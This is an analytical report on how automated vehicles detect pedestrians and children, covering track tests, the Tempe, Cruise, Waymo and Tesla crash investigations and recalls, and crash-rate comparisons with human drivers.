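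Clothing also had a surprisingly large effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, tested three 2023 models at 25 mph for *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An adult dummy crossed in front of each car in the dark, wearing black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like those on road workers' clothing. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The table gives the other two cars' average speed reductions with low beams on.

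| Car | Light on the crosswalk | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for a dummy wearing the strips, which help human drivers by highlighting the movement of a walking body. The CR-V also slowed less for white clothing in brighter light (20 lux) than in dimmer light (10 lux), and nobody has explained why. IIHS had earlier given the CR-V its second-best night rating, "advanced", in a test with dummies wearing black shirts and blue trousers.

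AAA found a similar problem in another Honda, the Accord, which at night neither warned nor braked for a dummy in full high-visibility clothing and hit it five times out of five. The same clothing raised the Malibu's successes from one to three and the Tesla's from four to five. The Camry avoided the dummy every time, with or without the clothing. Reflective clothing therefore impairs detection in some systems and improves it in others. None of these night tests used the child dummy, although the image tests suggest that a child in the dark is among the hardest people to detect.

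According to IIHS, automatic braking systems that detect pedestrians reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads.

### Small changes to the standard scene

Carmakers can tune their cars to a test if they know exactly which scene a rating body will use. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has changed its 2026 tests to address this problem. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reports research in which engineers altered standard scenes one detail at a time, by adding traffic cones, parking a car beside the road or partly hiding the pedestrian. Some cars that scored well in the standard scene then braked far less effectively. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position generally had a greater effect than changes to its surroundings.

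Cars also did worse when they had less time to react, for example when a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction and would be hit a quarter of the way across the car's front instead of in the middle. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the pedestrian walks 45 cm less before reaching the point of impact. Walking that distance at 5 km/h takes about a third of a second, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 4.5 m.

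Some of the new test conditions came from VERDAS, a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo, Toyota and two insurers. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, compared the standard scenes with crash records from Germany and Sweden. In 52 to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes, depending on the dataset, the pedestrian was crossing the path of a car going straight ahead. The share was higher among deaths. Something obstructed the view in 41% of the German crossing crashes, so a child darting out from behind a van is a realistic test, but in 55% there was no obstruction.

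The German reconstructions also show that cars slowed little before impact. Those that hit someone crossing from the right averaged 37 km/h two seconds before the collision and 33 km/h at impact. A car can stop from that speed within two seconds if it brakes promptly, so automatic braking could help a lot, provided it detects the person in time.

Under the 2026 scheme, about 80% of the points for frontal collisions still come from a standard range of conditions, roughly 10% from harder speeds and impact points, and another 10% from the added variations. Palao and colleagues explain that manufacturers predict how their cars will perform and Euro NCAP checks a random selection on the track. For rain, glare, unusual clothing and most other changes that affect perception, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturers' own data. This is a weak point because outsiders need an independent check on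 perception most.

In a working draft of the test matrix, a child dummy emerges from behind an obstruction at 5 km/h, and then at 6 to 8 km/h, in front of cars travelling at 10 to 60 km/h. The draft also lists a child dummy as an alternative to the adult in ordinary crossings. Comparing the two in those crossings would help separate the effect of size from that of parked cars. But Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' data for changes in target type, so the comparison may never produce a public track result.

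The project's members wrote a summary of VERDAS for the website of its funder, Vinnova. That summary, *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, confirms that the project's scenarios entered the 2026 protocol. However, Vinnova's *Verification methods for robust driver assist system performance 3 (VERDAS 3)*, which describes a follow-up project, expects relevant accident scenarios to be missing even after the update. The follow-up project aims to propose new ones for 2029.

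The United States has instead adopted a pass-or-fail rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. As NHTSA issued it in 2024, the standard requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians from September 2029 and to avoid any contact with the dummy in the tests. Adult dummies cross by day and in the dark, while the child dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

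### How far the results carry

A track test measures the combined effect of everything that happens between the sensors and the tyres. A late detection, a high threshold for braking or cold brakes can all raise the impact speed, but engineers outside the company can rarely tell which of these caused a failure, although a warning without braking is a useful clue.

The number of runs is small, so a car that avoids the dummy five times out of five could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The Camry's perfect score at night is therefore good evidence that it can detect a pedestrian in the dark, but much weaker evidence that it nearly always will.

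Tests that contain only real hazards also cannot penalise a car for false alarms. Petersson and colleagues list the balance between justified and false braking as one of the remaining difficulties in designing better scenarios.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) sets out the test conditions, the scoring and the dimensions of the obstructions so that different laboratories can repeat the test. The drawback is that manufacturers can use the same details to tune their cars to the test.

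The results do not transfer directly to driverless taxis. Emergency braking is a last resort for a car with a human driver, so it can reasonably wait until a collision is close. An automated driving system is supposed to slow down well before that. For its 2025 tests, AAA chose only models sold at retail, which excluded robotaxis. Robotaxi companies can test their own cars with dummies, as Cruise did, but such tests are weaker evidence than independent ones.

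In 2022 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released videos of a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, has an interest in the outcome because he runs a company that sells software to carmakers. Tesla demanded that the group remove the videos and said the tests misrepresented its technology. A video can show that a failure happened, but estimating how often such failures happen requires the results of every run, including those in which the car stopped, and a record of what the driver did with the pedals. AAA's 2019 report lists every run, and its test procedure required the driver to stay off the brake until the outcome was clear.

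Stopping was the right response in every test. AAA's drivers steered and kept the car in the centre of its lane. If the car failed to brake in time, it hit the dummy in front of it, and the only thing left to measure was the speed of the impact. None of the tests put a car in a situation where it could avoid either of two collisions but not both.

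## Crash investigations and recalls

When a self-driving car hits someone on a public road, investigators can often obtain the software's logs, which outside engineers on a test track rarely see. The logs can show whether the car failed to detect the person, misclassified them, or identified them correctly but responded badly.

In the United States, two federal agencies handle most crash investigations and recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make a manufacturer recall a product with a safety defect. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually sends new software to its cars without bringing them to a workshop, often before the public hears of the problem, and files a short description of the defect.

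### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road in Tempe. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died. The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline of how the software labelled her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
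|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
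| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 108 m away. Braking from 44 mph at 7 m/s², the hardest the software was allowed to brake, takes about 28 m, a distance the car covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. The software also limited how abruptly the car could brake, so the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum, increasing the stopping distance to about 41 m. The car could still have stopped in time if the software had recognised the danger a little over two seconds before impact, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before.

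The software kept changing her label among vehicle, other and bicycle. Each change erased her movement history, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Keeping the history might not have been enough to predict her crossing. Whenever a label lasted for more than a moment, the software predicted that she would move along the adjacent lane, because that is where vehicles and bicycles usually go. It could have predicted a crossing from her observed speed only if it had labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

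At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right, as if she were a fixed obstacle. But she was also walking to the right, and by 1.2 seconds before impact the plan was no longer possible.

After misclassifying what it detected, the system also mishandled the emergency. The software was designed to pause for one second before braking hard. The human operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but no sound alerted her that it had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the braking the software was permitted to use could not prevent the collision. As designed, it then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking at full force. The car had lost about 4 mph by then, but only because it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route.

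If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at under 18 mph instead of 39. If the braking had had to build up at the permitted rate, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing only the pause would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less than removing both the pause and the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

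The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system active, slightly varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an ordinary driver-assistance feature might well have saved her life.

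The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, including for about five of the last six seconds. The board also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, since the company knew its software was immature and relied on one person to catch the software's mistakes. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its movement history when its label changes.

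### A utility pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. The company then recalled the software in 672 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that a car could hit a pole, or a similar permanent object, if four conditions held at once:

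1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The second condition is rare public evidence of harm scoring in a car that carries passengers. It shows that Waymo's perception system rated objects by damage in some way, and that the rating affected whether the car avoided them. A car that braked for every plastic bag and drifting leaf would be a hazard, so the software needs some way, such as this score, to tell which objects the car can safely touch.

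In the filing, Waymo does not define damage, which could mean damage to the car, to the object or to people. It gives no scale or threshold for the score. It also does not say whether engineers wrote the scores by hand or a network learned them, or whether the planner ever used them to compare two possible collisions, as the child-or-tree case would require. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for a description of the cause.

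The crash is hard to categorize for the same reason. The perception system must have detected something, because it assigned a score. It might have labelled the pole correctly but underestimated the damage, which would be an error in the harm weight. Or it might have mistaken the pole for something softer, which would be a misclassification.

Harm weights normally matter most when the car has no clear path left. In this crash the car had another way to go, but a wrong score still contributed to the collision, because the car may not treat an object with a low enough score as an obstacle, a mistake few human drivers would make.

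The fourth condition also suggests that cars had missed some poles only because they were avoiding objects beside them. A car that steered around a parked van would also have missed the pole behind it, and nobody would have noticed the pole's low score. Waymo repaired both the software and the map, which now has a hard road edge in front of such poles. A car should therefore keep away from them even if the software still scores them too low.

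### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published the firms' findings in January 2024. The car had been tracking the woman before it hit her. It braked, ran her over and stopped.

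The software then misclassified the collision. It registered a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic, so the car drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The initial detection had worked, so the failure was mainly in how the car responded, although that response resulted from an error about where the car had been hit and where the woman was. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after such a crash.

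A fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026 began similarly. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. If that account is right, the other car started the crash, and what the Waymo could have done depends on how much time it had to react.

In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported that, according to internal Cruise documents, the company's cars might not drive with extra care around children, partly because Cruise lacked software that could reliably distinguish children from adults. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a wing mirror at 28 mph.

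Those documents raise the concern that software which treats a toddler as a short adult will not allow for the way toddlers move. This differs from the problem in photograph tests, where detectors miss children more often than adults, because the car in the mirror test had detected the dummy.

Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles, that it had since reduced the risk, and that none of its cars had hit a child on the road. But its cars had covered only about five million driverless miles, so they would probably have hit no children even if the true risk were ten times the estimate.

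### Santa Monica, 2026

The Waymo crash near a Santa Monica school raises the question of what counts as a failure when the car reacts quickly. Waymo said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, according to a statement reproduced in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, an article from the consumer site CarComplaints. Nothing published so far contradicts this. The impact speed of under 6 mph is Waymo's own figure, and the NTSB's preliminary findings give only the approach speed of 17 mph.

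Those findings also correct part of NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's inquiry and described the SUV that hid the child as double-parked. Video evidence later showed that the SUV was in a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign. The child got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. A queue of cars outside a school at 8.30 in the morning is a fairly strong sign that children may be getting out.

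The car had plenty of other cues. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, then turned left and driven past the queue. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal. But the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. On Waymo's figures, braking at 7 m/s² from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 m. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and started braking at the same point, it would have stopped in 3.2 m, before reaching her. She had also nearly crossed its path, since she came from its left and it hit her near the right headlight, so she might have got clear if it had arrived slightly later.

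The same arithmetic also supports Waymo to some extent. With the same braking distance, a car driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at about 19 mph. Waymo's car was already well below the limit, and a driver who only obeyed the limit could have hurt her much more badly.

The car handled the aftermath better than Cruise's had. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb. NHTSA is examining this response and the car's approach speed. The NTSB has not named a probable cause, and its investigation was still open in September 2026.

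### School buses and school zones

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing in front of it. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses too early after slowing or stopping for them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company had designed its software to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including school buses. After a release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users, a car waiting for a stopped bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

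The software recognised the bus, and this triggered the rule that made the car leave. The failure was entirely in how the software handled the bus, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It also said the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed a bus. But a bus can hide a child as effectively as a parked van does, so a passing car may have very little distance in which to detect the child. The company finished installing the corrected software in all 3,067 cars on November 17, 2025, and filed the recall in December.

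Another violation occurred on January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, where a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

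Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The Waymo drove much as the people around it did, but it did not drive as the law expects a careful driver to, which is a stricter meaning of "human-like". Waymo's internal safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then moved while a pupil was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when pupils were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company to ask whether it had complied.

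On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars. The agency noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but citations are an imperfect measure of violations because someone has to catch the car. NHTSA also has to establish why the later incidents happened. They could involve the original fault, a different software fault or mistakes by remote workers, and each would need its own remedy.

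In June 2026, Waymo issued another recall, covering nearly 4,000 robotaxis, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Software can make this mistake by missing the cones and barriers, or by detecting them all but failing to treat the road as closed.

According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, sent the agency links to three videos, and asked it to investigate about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The agency opened a file on October 9, 2026, to evaluate the allegation before deciding whether to investigate fully. This is an early step, though news reports called it a probe. The agency had not yet decided when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis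 Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared four days later. The file lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars might be misreading the signs, using a map without school hours, or reading the limit correctly and exceeding it.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that often comes before a recall.

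Tesla's system relies on cameras, so sun glare, fog and airborne dust can leave it with very little information. A separate function is supposed to detect this and alert the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did so only immediately before impact or not at all. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that in further crashes, revealed in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

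In these missed detections, the camera system's view was impaired, and the software meant to recognise this also failed. A driver who gets no warning may assume that the car can detect what they can see. The driver is supposed to catch such failures, but supervision works badly if the system gives no sign of trouble until the last moment. The Tempe operator's behaviour shows how easily attention wanders while a car appears to be driving well.

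Tesla updated the warning function after the pedestrian's death. According to Jalopnik, further analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for more data on whether drivers get enough time to respond.

Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped. That is plausible for a vehicle ahead but less certain for a pedestrian, whose radar reflection is much weaker. Uber's radar labelled the woman in Tempe as a vehicle, but it did detect her in the dark more than five seconds before the collision.

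### Whether any car chose what to hit

None of these investigations has reported a car deliberately choosing one victim over another. The Tempe car's software planned a path around the woman, and when that became impossible, there was no second target to choose. Cruise's car hit someone who had just landed in front of it. In Santa Monica the car braked, and the preliminary findings mention no attempt to swerve. In Phoenix the car hit a pole that stood alone in an alley.

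In the incident closest to a forced choice in these records, the human operator made the decision, not the software. The NTSB describes an earlier incident in Uber's test fleet in which an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car, a choice most people would probably approve of.

The lack of recorded cases is only moderate evidence that self-driving cars do not choose between unavoidable collisions. To identify such a choice, an investigator would need to know which paths the planner considered and how it scored them. The NTSB had unusually complete data from Uber and could reconstruct the plan to steer right. Waymo's filing on the pole collision mentions a damage score but doesn't give its value. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of rejected paths, so investigators might be unable to tell from the logs whether a swerve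 towards a tree was a choice or a lucky error.

The investigated crashes suggest where developers could prevent the most harm, and none of the remedies requires deciding whose life matters more. An earlier response would have helped in Tempe, a lower approach speed might have helped in Santa Monica, and the car in San Francisco needed only to stay where it was after the collision.

### What case reports leave out

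Whether a case reaches investigators has little to do with how common it is. A death, a child or a striking video attracts attention, while a car that detects a child early and slows down produces no report. Minor crashes are also recorded unevenly. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an unofficial registry, describes a stationary Waymo that a trailer scraped in Atlanta in October 2026. Waymo reported it because a passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. The same scrape might not have met that reporting requirement if the car had been empty.

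The Atlanta entry also omits the day of the crash and the street names, so it is hard to match the entry with a police report or visit the junction. Redaction can hide far more. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was on when one of its cars crossed a highway median and killed a man, but that the published record was redacted. Knowing that a system was on is not enough to tell whether it missed the edge of the road, misread it or steered badly, or whether the driver had overridden it.

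Companies write much of the crash evidence themselves, and they have reasons to word it carefully. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the San Francisco crash that left out the dragging. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report crashes.

Case reports also don't show how often failures happen relative to how much the cars drive. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. These records help describe what went wrong, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and inferred that other such incidents had probably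 already happened. To calculate a violation rate, the agency would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met. Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility are hard to interpret without knowing how far those Teslas drove in glare, fog and dust, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

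## Crash rates and simulated comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes the mileage that researchers need to turn its crash reports into a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with the number average human drivers would have had in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

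### Waymo's own figures

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The intervals here are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts. Even at the end of the interval least favorable to Waymo, its rate of pedestrian injury crashes was less than a sixth of the human rate.

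Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage data for each area, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of human injury crashes by almost half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the 93 expected pedestrian crashes become 63 and the reduction falls from 93% to 89%, so the correction accounts for little of the reduction.

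Waymo's staff did this analysis. Their earlier, peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the company's crash list and mileage, so its arithmetic is easy to check, but outsiders have to trust that the mileage is correct.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models, many of which have modern driver assistance. The second comparison partly addresses the common objection that the average human driver is too low a standard.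 Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics who say that a comparison with old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But emergency braking seems too weak to explain the pedestrian result, since IIHS credits it with a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

As critics point out, the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's figures therefore estimate the effect of replacing typical human driving with its cars, and are much weaker evidence of how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

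### Independent counts

For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own count, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases in which a human was driving. That left 736 crashes. They read the company's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and did not carry a well-known company's name.

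Only 22% passed that test, which is why raw crash totals for robotaxis look alarming. Infobae, for example, mentions 797 Waymo crashes reported in six months, but Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the crash rate at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

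The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different kinds of crash and different years, but their benchmarks may also explain part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. If those districts are more dangerous, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

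The crash descriptions, which the companies write, could cause an error in the other direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a language model to classify the descriptions in 2,450 federal reports and checked the results against the checkbox fields in the same reports. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description never mentioned the police. Anyone who relies on the descriptions will therefore undercount serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted any crash with an airbag deployment in the federal data, which should have caught some of the serious crashes that the descriptions miss.

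The descriptions also affected which vehicle the model labeled as the striking one. Damage locations showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model labeled it that way in only seven of them when it used the company's descriptions. Jang therefore used the damage data to compare rear-end collisions. Among the more severe ones, the self-driving car rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times it was rear-ended. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

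Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to be hurt. Jang looked at driverless crashes that involved a towed vehicle, a deployed airbag or an injury beyond the most minor. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% for robotaxis with people on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. They do not explain the pedestrian figures, since pedestrians are equally exposed whether or not the car is empty.

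Nobody can yet repeat the IIHS calculation for most other companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but had no usable mileage for either. California's regulator has collected some mileage data, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used for an early comparison in San Francisco. It found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but the data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. The IIHS data stop before Tesla's robotaxi service began, and US federal reports do not cover Chinese robotaxis on Chinese roads. Waymo's record is no evidence about either. It is also weak evidence about Waymo's own cars in snow or on country roads, since, as Quartz (2026) points out, they have driven only on urban roads that the company had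 mapped in advance.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with a reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The model calculates how a sober, attentive driver would respond in a given emergency.

The model first works out when the driver would react. Some emergencies develop slowly, like a car ahead that brakes gently, and others are obvious at once, like a child running out from behind a van. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls the time between the start and end of the surprising event the ramp-up time. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

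response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The modelled driver responds faster when the ramp-up is shorter. Changing *a* makes the driver quicker or slower, which is roughly like choosing a different percentile of the human population.

The driver then brakes or steers. Galloway (2023), in *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, gives the model's limits as 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²) for braking and 6.4 m/s² for sideways acceleration from steering. Braking builds up at 30 m/s³, reaching its maximum in about a quarter of a second. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls NIEON a pioneering model because it covers swerving as well as braking.

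Waymo has used the model to test its software on fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its researchers reconstructed the crashes and simulated the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested both Waymo's software and NIEON in 16 simulated emergencies that someone else had started. NIEON made five of the collisions less severe and failed to improve one, which implies that it avoided the other ten. It cut the total risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 93% for Waymo's software, which did better in every case.

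I find the 84% more informative than the 93% because it suggests that most of the benefit came from sobriety and attention, which NIEON also has. The software's faster or better response added a smaller amount. But 16 cases are few, and Waymo built the software, the model and the simulation. The choice of crashes also favours the software, because the sample includes only fatal crashes, which human drivers failed to avoid, and leaves out every situation that people handled well and the software might not have. No Waymo car was present at the original crashes, so the researchers had to model what its sensors would have detected. A simulation like this is therefore weak evidence on whether the perception system would have recognised everyone involved.

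### The 14 mph estimate for Santa Monica

Waymo used a model of this kind when it said that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph, while its car hit her at under 6 mph. Under the published braking limits, the modelled driver would need to brake for roughly 0.3 seconds before impact to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. A car that brakes in the same way and hits her at 6 mph must start about 2 m sooner, or just over a quarter of a second at 17 mph. Software could quite plausibly react that much faster than a person.

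The estimate is sensitive to the human driver's reaction time. If the driver had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16 mph. About 14 mph is a reasonable central estimate for a range of human drivers.

A more serious objection is that a careful driver might have been going slower. Suppose the modelled driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond, and the child appears at the same distance each time:

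| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | about 8 mph |
| 13 mph | stops about 0.7 m short |

With any response time between 0.5 and 1 second, the middle figure only varies from about 7 to 9 mph, and the 13 mph driver still stops. So a human driver going 4 mph slower would have avoided a collision that Waymo's software failed to avoid despite its faster reactions.

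Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between staying out of an emergency and responding well once in one, and their comparison measures only the response. The 14 mph estimate has the same limit, since it starts when the child appeared. A driver who had noticed children getting out of cars might also have been less surprised and reacted sooner than the formula predicts.

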